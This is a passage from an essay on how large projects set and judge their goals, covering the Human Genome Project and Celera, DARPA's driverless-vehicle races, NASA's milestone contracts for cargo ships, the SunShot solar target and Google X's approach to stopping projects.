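Human cells contain 23 pairs of chromosomes, and each chromosome holds one long molecule of DNA. The molecule is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. Genes are stretches of this chain that cells use as instructions, mostly for making proteins. Sequencing means working out the order of the letters. The human genome, one full set of chromosomes, has about 3 billion letters.

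No machine could read a chromosome from end to end. The machines of the 1990s read a few hundred letters at a time, so laboratories made many copies of the DNA, broke the copies at random places, read the pieces and used computers to match the overlaps. In this tiny example the first three lines are pieces and the last is the reconstruction:

```
GATTACCGT
     CCGTTAGC
          AGCCAT
GATTACCGTTAGCCAT
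```

The method is difficult to use on human DNA because about half of it consists of repeated passages, and a short piece from one copy fits equally well into many others. Researchers therefore made maps first, finding landmarks along each chromosome and using them to order larger pieces, typically 100,000 to 200,000 letters long. They could then break up and reassemble each larger piece separately, without interference from repeats elsewhere in the genome.

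By 1990 laboratories around the world had read about 5 million letters of human DNA, less than 0.2% of the total.

### The terms and the objectors

In 1986 Charles DeLisi of the US Department of Energy, which had long studied radiation damage to genes, began funding research on sequencing the genome. Two years later a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended a 15-year project at about $200 million a year. Congress gave money to both the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the NIH put James Watson, who had discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick, in charge of its part of the project. The agencies set October 1990 as the start of the 15 years.

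Many biologists thought this was a mistake. Rechsteiner (1990), a biochemist at the University of Utah, wrote to the acting head of the NIH that the project was "mediocre science and terrible science policy". Utz, in *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea*, counts 55 scientists at 33 institutions who sent letters against it. They argued that:

- $200 million a year would pay for 1,000 ordinary research grants;
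- about 95% of human DNA does not code for proteins, and much of it was probably junk;
- reading it would be drudgery that taught young scientists nothing;
- researchers had already found the genes for cystic fibrosis and muscular dystrophy without the full sequence, so it would be better to start with the regions linked to disease.

In *Yes*, a magazine article against the project, Bernard Davis complained that the idea had come from an administrator and not from geneticists with a pressing need. He thought politicians liked it because the goal was as definite and visible as putting a man on the Moon. Rechsteiner worried about accountability and asked what anyone could say if, after 15 years, the scientists claimed to be only half finished.

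The critics were wrong about the cost and the date. They were partly right about junk DNA, because only about 2% of the genome codes for proteins. Some of the rest controls when genes switch on, but the function of much of it is still unknown. Janet Stavnezer, who had made the junk argument in 1990, told Utz's institute years later that the project had been "most important and wonderful". Nobody can test whether 1,000 ordinary grants a year would have achieved more.

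### Price and output before the sequence

In *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the NIH and the Energy Department set targets for the first five years and put off most of the sequencing until it was cheaper. Laboratories that sequenced routinely were spending $2 to $5 on each letter of DNA whose accuracy they had confirmed. At that price the genome would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion, two to five times the budget for the whole project. The agencies set a target of 50 cents a letter, which would cut the total to $1.5 billion.

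Even 50 cents a letter was too expensive. The planners expected to spend about half of their money on human DNA and half on simpler organisms, databases, training and the study of ethical questions. If that split held for 15 years, the human half would come to $1.5 billion. Sequencing the human genome at 50 cents a letter would use all of it, leaving nothing for maps or new machines. The planners therefore wrote that the price would eventually have to fall well below 50 cents, and that they would not consider sequencing even one whole chromosome until it did.

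In the best laboratories, one person with one machine could finish about 2,000 letters of DNA a day. At that rate, sequencing the genome would take 1.5 million working days, or ten years for about 600 people with a machine each.

The agencies revised the plan in 1993 and again in 1998.

| Plan | Maps | Price per finished letter | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Genetic map with markers 2 to 5 centimorgans apart; physical landmarks every 100,000 letters | 50 cents | 10 million human letters in five years, and 20 million from other organisms |
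| 1993 | The same two maps | 50 cents, expected by 1996 | 50 million letters a year by 1998; 80 million in total |
| 1998 | 100,000 places where people's DNA differs by one letter | 25 cents | 500 million letters a year; whole human sequence by the end of 2003 |

A genetic map orders markers by how often parents pass them on together. Two markers are one centimorgan apart if they separate in 1% of transmissions, and in human DNA that distance averages about a million letters.

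Francis Collins, who had just succeeded Watson at the NIH, and David Galas, who had run the Energy Department's side, explained the 1993 revision in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*. They thought laboratories might cut the cost of sequencing to 50 cents a letter by 1996 but would still be far too slow. At their target of 50 million letters a year, the genome would take 60 years, so they were counting on output continuing to grow exponentially. They wanted $100 million a year immediately for sequencing technology alone. The whole project received $171 million that year, though planners had calculated that it needed $219 million. Collins and Galas also dropped a target of supporting 600 trainees a year, because too few places could teach biology and computing together.

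By October 1998 the project was ahead of most of its other targets. Researchers had completed the genetic map in 1994, with markers one centimorgan apart, and had found 52,000 physical landmarks against a target of 30,000. Laboratories had finished 291 million letters of DNA, more than three times the target, and the large centres were paying about 50 cents for each. But more than half of the 15 years had gone, and only 6% of the human genome was finished. At the laboratories' current capacity, the rest would have taken about 30 years. Rechsteiner's question would have been fair then, and the best answer was that output and price were improving fast enough to make the last years far more productive than the first.

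The project's planners could wait for better sequencing machines because they had committed to a price and an output, whereas the Fifth Generation's engineers had committed to one kind of processor. When better machines came on the market, the centres bought them. The delay also made the project less dependent on early funding than Apollo had been, because the most expensive step came last.

### What counted as finished

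To count as complete, the sequence could contain at most one error in 10,000 letters and had to cover 95% of the part of the genome that contains genes.

The project allowed no more than one error in 10,000 letters because two people's DNA differs at roughly one letter in every 1,000. If the sequence had also contained one error in every 1,000 letters, researchers comparing it with a patient's DNA could not have told real differences from mistakes. The standard still allowed 300,000 errors in the whole genome.

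The coverage standard was narrower than the original goal. In 1990 the agencies had aimed for the complete sequence of human DNA, and in 1997 the scientists still had a long-term goal of no gaps. The standard they finally used to report their results left out the tightly packed, highly repetitive regions, many of them around the middles of the chromosomes, which no method of the time could assemble. Narrowing the goal was sensible, since those regions contain few genes and waiting for them would have delayed everything else. It also meant that the agencies running the project were grading their own work.

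Their claim was still easy to check, because the centres published the sequence as they produced it. The Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data* summarises what the project's scientists and funders agreed at two meetings in Bermuda. In 1996 they decided that all human sequence from large publicly funded centres should be in the public domain. Centres would release stretches of more than about 1,000 letters as soon as possible, some of them automatically every day. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute (2012), the earlier American rule had allowed six months, and in 1997 the institute began requiring release within 24 hours. One aim of the Bermuda rules was to prevent any centre from gaining a privileged position. Daily release also helped the centres spot each other's errors and avoid duplicating work, as biologists sequencing the DNA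 of a small worm had already found.

The second meeting, in 1997, limited a claim on a region to a year and let a centre claim only about three times as much as it had released in the previous year. A centre therefore couldn't reserve a chromosome simply by announcing that it would sequence it.

The scientists also agreed to check each other's work. Each centre would send its raw data to two others, which would reassemble it and look for mistakes, and the scientists hoped the two would compete to find the most. In *The Human Genome Project*, Collins, Morgan and Patrinos (2003) call the results "very illuminating and reassuring". Morgan worked for the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that paid for much of the sequencing, and Patrinos ran the Energy Department's programme. The three also write that the NIH followed each centre's output through weekly reports, and that eight scientists were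 responsible for the individual chromosomes and had to justify about 27,000 joins between pieces.

The checkers worked on the same project, so their checks were weaker than an outside audit. But anyone with a computer could download the genome sequence itself, whereas the Polaris office had shown its overseers charts about the work.

### Celera moves the dates

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter formed a company, Celera Genomics, to sequence the human genome within three years. Celera planned to skip the mapping, break up the whole genome at once, reassemble it by computer and sell access to the data.

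That October the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to the end of 2003 and promised a less accurate working draft, covering at least 90% of the genome, by the end of 2001. Goodman reported in *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* that the planners themselves called the agenda "audacious". Four months later, at a meeting in Houston, Collins proposed to bring the draft forward by 18 months, to the spring of 2000. The centres had read less than 15% of the genome. Attempts to raise output more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed, and Collins was asking for about a tenfold increase within months. The directors agreed. Their new machines worked badly at first, but by January 2000 the project's 20 centres were reading 1,000 letters a second, as many as the best laboratories of the mid-1980s had read in a day.

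Collins and colleagues play down Celera's part. They say leaders of the large centres had been calling for a dramatic speed-up since the mid-1990s and that a draft would help people find disease genes, though they admit they feared the genome might become available only to paying subscribers. The agencies had also begun revising their plan before Celera appeared, so some acceleration was probably coming anyway. The second change is harder to explain without Celera, because planners would not normally choose a tenfold increase on untested machines. A New York Times report, summarised in California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*, judged the competition enormously beneficial overall. The rivalry could have this effect only because the project had already spent eight years on maps and cheaper methods.

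Celera changed its own standard too. In April 2000 Collins told a conference that the company had promised to check its data ten times and had checked it only three, according to The Washington Times (2000). Celera replied that its technology had worked better than expected and made many planned steps unnecessary. Its parent company's shares fell 23% that day. Celera also used the public project's data in its own assembly, which the Bermuda rules allowed anyone to do, so its result is not evidence of what it would have achieved alone.

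### Three announcements

| Date | Result | Coverage | Errors and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | Working draft | About 90% of the gene-containing part | About 1 error in 1,000 letters; over 150,000 gaps |
| April 2003 | Finished sequence | About 99% of the gene-containing part, or 92% of the whole genome | Less than 1 error in 10,000; under 400 gaps |
| March 2022 | Gap-free sequence | Every chromosome except the Y | No gaps |

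President Bill Clinton announced the draft at the White House on 26 June 2000, with Collins and Venter beside him. The two teams had failed to agree on a merger, so Patrinos negotiated a joint announcement instead. Democracy Now!'s *Scientists Crack Genetic Code of Human Life* reported that people were calling the draft the biological equivalent of the Moon landing. This was premature, because less than a third of the genome had reached the finished standard. The teams published separate papers in February 2001, and Celera then stopped sequencing the human genome.

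The public project continued and was declared complete in April 2003, in time for the fiftieth anniversary of Watson and Crick's discovery. Collins and colleagues report that it covered at least 98% of the gene-containing part of the genome, and a later copy of the same table in the Department of Energy's *U.S. Human Genome Project Research Goals* gives 99%. Both figures exceed the 95% target. By then the centres could finish 1.4 billion letters a year at less than 9 cents each, against targets of 500 million and 25 cents. At 9 cents a letter, the whole genome would have cost $270 million.

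Utz reports that most people put the total cost close to the original $3 billion, and the NIH's usual figure is $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Both figures cover only American spending. In 1990 the planners had asked for the full $3 billion whatever other countries contributed, but by 1998 the American agencies expected to produce 60 to 70% of the sequence and foreign partners the rest. The project therefore came in under its American budget, but the worldwide cost of the sequence was higher than these figures.

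The remaining 8% took another 19 years. The international Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, named after the tips of the chromosomes, added nearly 200 million letters using machines that read tens of thousands of letters at a time, and sometimes more than a million. Pieces that long can span a repeat and include the unique sequence on either side. The group also made assembly easier by choosing a line of cells whose two copies of each chromosome are almost identical. Those cells have no Y chromosome, and scientists completed its sequence in 2023. The project finished more than two years early by its own test, but scientists did not meet the literal goal set in 1990 until long after the 2005 deadline.

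### What Celera's rights did to later research

For two years the dispute over free data gave economists a natural experiment. Celera published its draft in 2001 but kept contractual rights over genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research, but companies had to pay for access and negotiate a licence for any product. Each gene became free once the public centres had sequenced it, and everyone knew this would happen by 2003.

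Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, tracked 1,682 such genes, about 6% of those then known. By 2009, the average Celera gene had 1.2 scientific publications linking it to a human trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

Those gaps might only mean that the public centres reached the most promising genes first. Williams therefore checked whether research on a gene increased after Celera's rights ended, and whether genes that Celera had held for longer attracted less work. Among the Celera genes, signs of a gene's likely value did not predict when the public centres reached it, so the timing was close to random for this purpose. Williams estimates that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%, and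 that the effect persisted after the rights ended.

The study does not show that Celera did more harm than good. If the company brought the whole genome forward by a year or two, research on every gene started sooner, which might outweigh a loss on 6% of them. Williams suggests that a government could have had the earlier genome without the lost research by paying Celera a lump sum to release its data. The finding may apply only to this kind of contract. When Williams and the economist Bhaven Sampat later studied ordinary patents on human genes, they found little or no effect on follow-on research.

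### The leaders' own lessons

In an account written in the month the project ended, Collins and colleagues contrast its "bottom-up" decisions, which came from scientists and expert panels, with the top-down command of the Manhattan Project. They also stress explicit milestones and having enough qualified staff to track them. The NIH moved money towards the centres that kept improving and phased out those that fell behind. According to Collins and colleagues, meeting the goals was not enough to keep a centre going.

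These lessons are believable, but they come from three people judging their own work, and their table of goals and results leaves out the abandoned training target. The most important decision also fits their description poorly. In Houston the date came from Collins, and the centre directors, several of whom depended on his institute for funding, accepted it.

Stable goals may have mattered as much as management style. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the project kept its momentum after Watson resigned in 1992, even though his successor took over nearly a year later. It credits the project's clear goals and the number of institutions that shared ownership of them. It also thinks the Human Genome Project succeeded where Europe's later Human Brain Project failed partly because the genome project's first goal was to develop the technology it lacked.

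### The medical promises

In 1990 the agencies predicted that the project would help scientists to understand and eventually treat many of the more than 4,000 genetic diseases. They gave no date for this and said that medical applications were not among the project's immediate objectives. Nixon's cancer programme had made a medical promise without a technical goal that its scientists knew how to reach. The genome project kept its medical predictions separate from its technical goal, so its managers were accountable only for producing the sequence.

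Politicians and the press were less careful. Clinton predicted at the White House in 2000 that the genome would transform the treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". Doctors can now often identify a child's rare disease by sequencing the child's DNA, though only about one rare disease in twenty has an approved treatment. They also choose some cancer drugs according to the mutations in a tumour. Treatment of most common diseases has changed much less, because hundreds or thousands of genetic differences each add a little to the risk.

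Finding the gene behind a disease was only one step towards treating it. Researchers found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, before the project began, and the first drug to act on the faulty protein reached patients in 2012. Scientists had known the cause of sickle cell disease since the 1950s, but regulators first approved a gene-editing treatment for it in late 2023. The treatment restarts production of the form of haemoglobin that babies make before birth. The genome project and the catalogues of human variation that followed it allowed researchers to compare the DNA of many people and find the gene that shuts this production off. The editing cuts a stretch of DNA that does not code for any protein, the kind that critics in 1990 had called junk.

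## 2000–2020: prizes, milestone payments and cost targets

The Human Genome Project paid its laboratories for work in progress, so taxpayers bore the loss when a laboratory fell short. Between 2000 and 2020, American agencies tried other ways of getting outsiders to meet public goals. The outsiders chose their own methods and often risked their own money. The Defense Department offered prizes for driverless vehicles, NASA paid companies a fixed sum for each agreed stage of building a cargo spacecraft, and the Energy Department published a target price for solar power.

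### A law and three races

In October 2000 Congress set a goal in *Public Law 106–398* that one third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. Vehicles that soldiers drove by remote control counted as unmanned. The goal covered only vehicles that the Army bought through its Future Combat System, a planned family of new networked vehicles, and not its existing tanks. The law set no penalty for missing the date. Congress chose 2015 before the main feasibility study, the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, which came out in 2002 and examined whether the technology could be ready in time for the Army's programme.

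In 2003, DARPA decided to use its recently gained power to award cash prizes to promote work on driverless vehicles. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) explains that few groups worked on these vehicles and that their prototypes often moved very slowly. DARPA wanted to bring in new people and reach average speeds of 15 to 20 miles an hour.

DARPA would award the prize to the fastest vehicle to cross a desert course in under ten hours with nobody on board or steering remotely. Teams could not use federal money. In 2005 DARPA closed the area weeks ahead and revealed the route two hours before the start, so no team could rehearse it. Staff followed each vehicle and could stop it by radio but not steer it.

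| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 60 miles in a mock city, with traffic |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Prizes | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Finalists | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None | 5, of which 4 within the limit | 6 |
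| Best result | 7.4 miles (Carnegie Mellon) | 6 hours 53 minutes (Stanford) | Just over 4 hours (Carnegie Mellon) |

The vehicles did badly in the 2004 race. One flipped at its first sharp turn, another got tangled in wire, and the leader got stuck on a bank of earth. In the 2005 race, nineteen months later, all but one of the finalists went further than the 2004 leader. DARPA (2006) told Congress that all the 2005 vehicles were mechanically capable of finishing, so the race was largely a test of software. Stanford's team concentrated on software. It fitted an ordinary Volkswagen with lasers, a camera and radar, and used machine learning to work out which ground was safe to drive on.

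In 2007 the vehicles also had to obey traffic laws and avoid cars driven by stunt drivers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007).

Anyone could check the results of the desert races, because a vehicle either reached the finish or did not. Scoring the city race took more judgement. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reports that 150 DARPA officials scored the vehicles using the California driver's handbook.

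#### Who paid

Every vehicle failed in 2004, so DARPA kept its $1 million prize, and the teams and their sponsors absorbed the loss. The 2005 race cost DARPA $9.8 million, including the $2 million prize. The Register (2006) reported that the most successful vehicles cost well over $1 million each and relied on equipment donated by companies. The five vehicles that finished in 2005 therefore probably cost more than $5 million in total, and only Stanford won a prize.

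The prize money was probably not the main attraction. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Innovation Inducement Prizes* notes that some experts think publicity can matter more than money. DARPA's authority to give cash prizes lapsed before its 2007 race for driverless cars, and New Atlas reported that the agency planned to hand out trophies until a senior official approved the money.

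Prizes suit entrants who can afford to lose, such as universities and companies with something to advertise. DARPA seems to have found this limiting. For its 2007 Urban Challenge, it gave 11 teams up to $1 million each to develop their vehicles (The Future of Things, *DARPA's Urban Challenge 2007*, 2007). These payments moved part of the risk back to taxpayers.

#### What the races added

DARPA said after the 2004 race that without the race, there would probably have been little progress unless substantial new money was invested. The agency was defending its own programme, and the races also drew on earlier public spending. Carnegie Mellon, for example, had been building driverless vehicles since the Strategic Computing programme in the 1980s. But Stanford's team formed in July 2004, four months after the first race, and won the October 2005 race. That is good evidence that the race brought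 in people who would otherwise have worked on something else.

The races also produced useful equipment. A small California team built a rotating sensor with 64 lasers that scanned in every direction, and the inventor's company, Velodyne, sold it to most of the teams that finished in 2007. In 2009 Google hired leaders from the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for its driverless car project. The races plausibly brought driverless cars forward by several years, though cheaper sensors and computers would probably have led someone to build them eventually.

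#### What happened to the 2015 goal

The Army's Future Combat System went badly. According to IEEE Spectrum's *US Army's Future Combat Systems Program Formally Terminated*, the Army's cost estimate rose from $92 billion in 2003 to $160 billion in 2006, and others estimated $200 billion to $300 billion. In April 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates recommended cancelling the programme's crewed vehicles, partly because their designs did not reflect lessons from the fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) “Spin-Outs” and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)*. The Army had spent about $18 billion on research and development by then, mostly on things other than robots.

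The cancellation removed the fleet to which the 2015 goal was meant to apply, but officials kept quoting the goal in a broader form. In July 2012 the *UGS Roadmap Addendum* (2012) from RS JPO, the military's robotics office, described it as one third of all ground systems. This loose wording made the goal much harder to meet. Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, later said that the Army would fall well short because the target had proved too expensive and too difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. Nobody was penalised for the shortfall.

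The races had shown that vehicles could follow a desert track or drive through a quiet town. They had not tested whether vehicles could cross ground with no track while under fire, as the Army needed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) quotes an official running an Army test, who said in June 2024 that industry was "nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy". It also reports that the Army decided in May 2025 to halt its latest robotic combat vehicle, priced at almost $3 million per vehicle.

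Demand from the war in Ukraine has since done more than the 2015 deadline did to bring ground robots into use. By November 2026 the Pentagon was starting to follow Ukraine in using them more widely, although many of the American machines are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys (Croxton, 2026, *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*).

### Paying for cargo ships by the milestone

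NASA was due to retire the space shuttle around 2010 and needed another way to supply the International Space Station. In 2006 it started Commercial Orbital Transportation Services, a programme in which private companies would develop their own rockets and cargo ships with some NASA funding. That August it awarded up to $278 million to SpaceX, a four-year-old company that had not yet reached orbit, and up to $207 million to Rocketplane Kistler.

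For new rockets, NASA normally repaid a company's costs and added a fee, so an overrun cost the taxpayer more and could even earn the contractor more. Under milestone agreements, NASA instead paid a fixed price for each of a series of results, such as passing a design review, raising private finance, test-firing an engine and flying a demonstration mission. Each result had a date and a written test of success. NASA paid when the company met the test, and paid nothing extra if the work had cost more than expected. The companies owned the vehicles and could sell launches to other customers.

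A prize pays one winner at the end, so a team needs enough money to last until then. Milestone payments give a small company cash along the way and let NASA see early whether the company is in trouble.

NASA soon dropped Rocketplane Kistler. The company had taken over a reusable rocket from an earlier company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it and went bankrupt. Its agreement with NASA required it to raise several hundred million dollars more from private investors, and it missed the deadlines. NASA ended the agreement in October 2007 after paying about $32 million, and in February 2008 gave $170 million of the remaining money to Orbital Sciences, an established maker of small rockets and satellites. Rocketplane Kistler failed because of its finances rather than its engineering, and this became clear through the financing milestones when NASA had spent less than a sixth of the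 money it had promised.

#### Late, and only partly fixed in price

Both of the other companies completed their demonstrations, but late. SpaceX was supposed to complete its demonstration flights by September 2009. Its Dragon capsule first flew in December 2010 and reached the station in May 2012, more than two and a half years behind schedule. Orbital had promised a demonstration by the end of 2010 but did not reach the station until September 2013.

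The companies bore much of the cost of these delays, because NASA paid for a flight only after they had made it. Both ended up putting more of their own money into development than NASA did. NASA bore some of the cost too. It stocked up the station with an extra shuttle mission in July 2011, in case the new ships were late. The price of each milestone was fixed, but NASA could add new ones, and it added $118 million worth for each company to pay for more testing.

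In December 2008, before either company had flown its new rocket, NASA also signed much larger contracts, worth $1.6 billion to SpaceX for 12 deliveries and $1.9 billion to Orbital for eight. Unlike the synthetic fuels plants, the cargo ships had a guaranteed buyer, which probably did as much as the milestone payments to keep the companies going and their investors committed. The government later used the same approach on a larger scale with vaccines.

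Having two suppliers proved useful when an Orbital rocket exploded in October 2014 and a SpaceX rocket broke up in June 2015. NASA lost the cargo that both were carrying to the station, but the station stayed in operation.

#### What the rocket would have cost NASA

In 2011 NASA compared what SpaceX had spent developing its Falcon 9 rocket with the prediction of a cost model that NASA shares with the Air Force. The model estimates the cost of a new rocket from the weight and complexity of its parts and the cost of past programmes. The estimate was about $4.0 billion if NASA had developed Falcon 9 in its usual way and about $1.7 billion with a more commercial approach. SpaceX had spent about $300 million, plus $90 million on a smaller rocket whose technology it partly reused, and NASA checked both figures.

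The claim that SpaceX built the rocket for a tenth of NASA's price comes from the $4.0 billion figure, which is the least favourable comparison for NASA. When the agency reran the model that August with better information about the design, its estimate fell to about $1.4 billion for a traditional contract and about $440 million for a fixed-price one. SpaceX was still cheaper, but most of the original gap came from NASA's assumptions in the model. SpaceX's $300 million also excludes the Dragon capsule. Even so, the rocket cost less than a third of the revised traditional estimate, a saving that is hard to dismiss.

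Outsiders could easily check the main result by watching a capsule arrive at the station. NASA published the agreements with some details blacked out, but outsiders could not see the companies' accounts.

It is harder to say what would have happened without the programme. SpaceX announced the Falcon 9 in 2005, before NASA chose the company, so it already meant to build a rocket of this kind. But it was nearly out of money in late 2008, and its founder, Elon Musk, has said that the December contract saved it. The station would probably have survived, because Russian, European and Japanese ships were also delivering cargo. The programme's most important effect may therefore have been on the launch business, where the Falcon 9 later took much of the world market.

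### SunShot and the price of solar power

In February 2011 Energy Secretary Steven Chu announced the SunShot Initiative, a name chosen to recall Kennedy's Moon programme. It aimed to cut the cost of solar power by about 75% by 2020, to roughly 6 cents a kilowatt-hour for large solar farms without subsidies. Chu expected solar at that price to compete with other sources of electricity across the country. Unlike the synthetic fuels targets, which specified how much to produce, SunShot set a target price and left buyers to decide how much solar power to buy.

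The target used a measure called the levelised cost of electricity, which spreads the whole cost of a power station over the electricity it produces:

cost per kilowatt-hour = (yearly repayment of the building cost + yearly running cost) ÷ yearly output

Suppose a one-kilowatt piece of a solar farm costs $1,000 to build and produces 1,500 kilowatt-hours a year. If repaying investors costs $75 a year and upkeep costs $15, the electricity costs $90 ÷ 1,500, or 6 cents a kilowatt-hour. If investors want a return of about 10% instead of about 6%, the repayment rises to around $105 a year, and electricity from the same panels costs 8 cents. A cost target of this kind therefore means little unless it specifies the rate of return, the sunshine and the life of the plant. The department specified all three, using the sunshine of an average American location.

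In September 2017 the US Department of Energy announced that large solar farms had met the SunShot programme's 2020 cost target three years early. The cost of their electricity had fallen from about 28 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to 6 cents. The announcement was accurate but covered only part of the programme. Electricity from panels on houses still cost about 16 cents, against a target of around 10, and panels on commercial buildings had not met their target either.

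The department graded itself: it set the target, chose the assumptions and relied on estimates from its own National Renewable Energy Laboratory. But outside evidence supported the department's assessment. That autumn the investment bank Lazard, which publishes its own yearly comparison, put unsubsidised power from large solar farms at 4 to 6 cents, and developers were signing contracts to sell electricity at publicly available prices.

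#### Would it have happened anyway?

Much of the fall came from cheaper solar panels, and SunShot probably didn't cause that part. World panel prices more than halved between early 2011 and the end of 2012, and research that SunShot funded in 2011 could hardly have reached factories by then. Chinese manufacturers had built far more capacity than the world needed, and they cut prices to stay in business.

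In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) analysed the longer decline in the cost of solar panels, which fell by about 97% between 1980 and 2012. They calculated how much of the fall came from changes in factors such as the amount and price of silicon, the size of factories and the share of sunlight that panels turn into electricity, then linked those changes to their underlying causes. Public and private research contributed most over the whole period, but after 2001 larger factories became almost as important. They attribute about 60% of the decline to policies that enlarged the market, which gave companies a reason to build big factories and pay for their own research.

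Most of those policies were not American. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, and its electricity customers paid for much of the early growth. China then built the factories. *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains* (Helveston, He and Davidson, 2022) estimates that buying panels on a world market saved American installers about $24 billion between 2008 and 2020, compared with a gradual switch to domestic manufacturers. The estimate depends on American factories learning more slowly on their own, but it is hard to dispute that the world market saved money. The US government partly worked against its own target by putting tariffs on Chinese panels from 2012.

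SunShot also funded solar thermal plants, which use mirrors to heat a fluid and drive a turbine. They had the same 6-cent target, but no country was mass-producing their parts on a scale close to that of solar panels. Their cost roughly halved, to about 10 cents in 2017, but missed the target. The technologies differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that American research money alone would not have brought solar panels to 6 cents by 2017. The department's work probably helped more with costs that foreign factories could not reduce, such as installation, permits and grid connection.

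If SunShot had failed, taxpayers would have lost only a few hundred million dollars a year in research grants, because a price target doesn't bind anyone to meet it. The fall in prices that let the Energy Department meet one of its goals early did cause losses for manufacturers that could not match it. One of them, the Californian company Solyndra, went bankrupt in September 2011 and left taxpayers to cover most of a $535 million loan that the department had guaranteed under a separate programme.

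## 2010–2023: company moonshots and the Human Brain Project

While American agencies were trying out prizes and milestone payments, technology companies gave the word "moonshot" a new meaning. At Google's X laboratory, set up in 2010, it meant a radical idea that the company would drop quickly if it looked like failing. The older meaning survived elsewhere. A Texas cancer centre launched a Moon Shots Program in 2012, and a year later the European Union began funding a neuroscientist who had promised to simulate the human brain within ten years.

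### How X stops projects

X looks for huge problems that it might solve with a radical approach and a breakthrough technology. Astro Teller, who heads X as Captain of Moonshots, tells teams to start by trying to prove that their project cannot work, so that they find a fatal flaw before they have spent much. X has paid bonuses to people who ended their own projects. Teller's favourite example, as Haigh retells it, is a cargo airship. The team believed it had solved the main technical problems, but the first airship would have cost $200 million to design and build. X prefers to learn from many cheap mistakes and would not spend that much to get a first result, so it ended the project.

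Waymo, the driverless car company, is the best-known "graduate" of X, which uses the word for projects that become businesses. Google started the work in 2009, and its founders first asked the engineers to have a car drive ten 100-mile routes in California without a person having to take over. The engineers finished within about two years. Waymo opened a taxi service with nobody at the wheel to the general public in 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix, and now runs such taxis in several American cities.

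Loon, a plan to provide internet access from balloons in the stratosphere, started in 2011. The balloons worked well enough to connect people in Peru after floods and in Puerto Rico after a hurricane, and in 2020 Loon began a commercial service in Kenya. Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed Loon in January 2021 because it could not get Loon's costs low enough to make a lasting business.

X dropped the airship before building one but kept Loon going for almost ten years, so how well its rule about stopping early works depends on what the team is unsure of. Engineers can often test a technical doubt cheaply. The main doubt about Loon was whether phone companies would pay enough for balloon coverage in poor and remote places, and X could settle that only by building the service and trying to sell it. X does not publish what its projects cost, so outsiders cannot tell whether stopping early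 has saved more money than it wasted.

### Goals a team expects to miss

Google also uses two kinds of internal goal. Teams must meet "committed" goals in full, moving people and money if necessary, but aren't expected to meet "aspirational" goals completely. Google scores aspirational goals from 0 to 1 and looks for an average of about 0.7, because a team that always scores 1 has probably aimed too low.

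Aspirational goals can work well inside a company, where everybody knows which goals are aspirational, but they cause trouble in public. If a company announces that it will do something by 2030, outsiders take this as a commitment, while its managers may be content to get 70% of the way. Companies' climate targets raise the same problem. Some goals also cannot usefully be met in part. An Apollo crew that reached lunar orbit in 1969 but never landed would have travelled nearly all the way to the Moon without doing what Kennedy promised.

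### Haigh's objection

Haigh thinks X's method is the exact opposite of Apollo's, which combined a fixed aim, known science and enormous spending. When NASA had two workable ways to do something, it chose the better-proven and more expensive one. Apollo brought no direct economic return. He estimates that a project taking the same share of today's economy would cost about $600 billion. He would reserve the word "moonshot" for projects that make no commercial sense.

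Companies have occasionally taken risks on that scale. In the 1960s IBM reportedly committed twice its annual revenue to its new System/360 family of computers. Haigh calculates that the same commitment from Alphabet would have been over $200 billion, a thousand times the cost of the airship that X could not afford.

Haigh compares X's approach with ARPANET, the computer network that DARPA started in 1969. It grew into the internet, which about half the world was using when he wrote. ARPANET received less than a thousandth of Apollo's money and changed constantly to suit its users. Email turned out to be their favourite use, though the planners had not cited it to justify the network. Haigh does not argue that X should copy Apollo. He wants Google to call its work research and development.

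He also shows that company methods have not reproduced Apollo's result. Google sponsored a $30 million prize, announced in 2007, for the first private team to land a robot on the Moon. It expired in 2018 with no winner.

Haigh is right that X's and NASA's methods differ, but he exaggerates when he says that NASA went ahead without building testable prototypes, since his own article describes the ground tests and the Gemini flights. His definition is also too narrow to be useful, because it would exclude any programme that aims at a product people want, including cheap solar power. The more important difference is accountability. If Apollo had missed Kennedy's deadline, anyone could have seen it. X rarely announces a specific task or deadline, and it decides for itself whether a stopped project was a sensible lesson or a mistake.

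### MD Anderson and Watson

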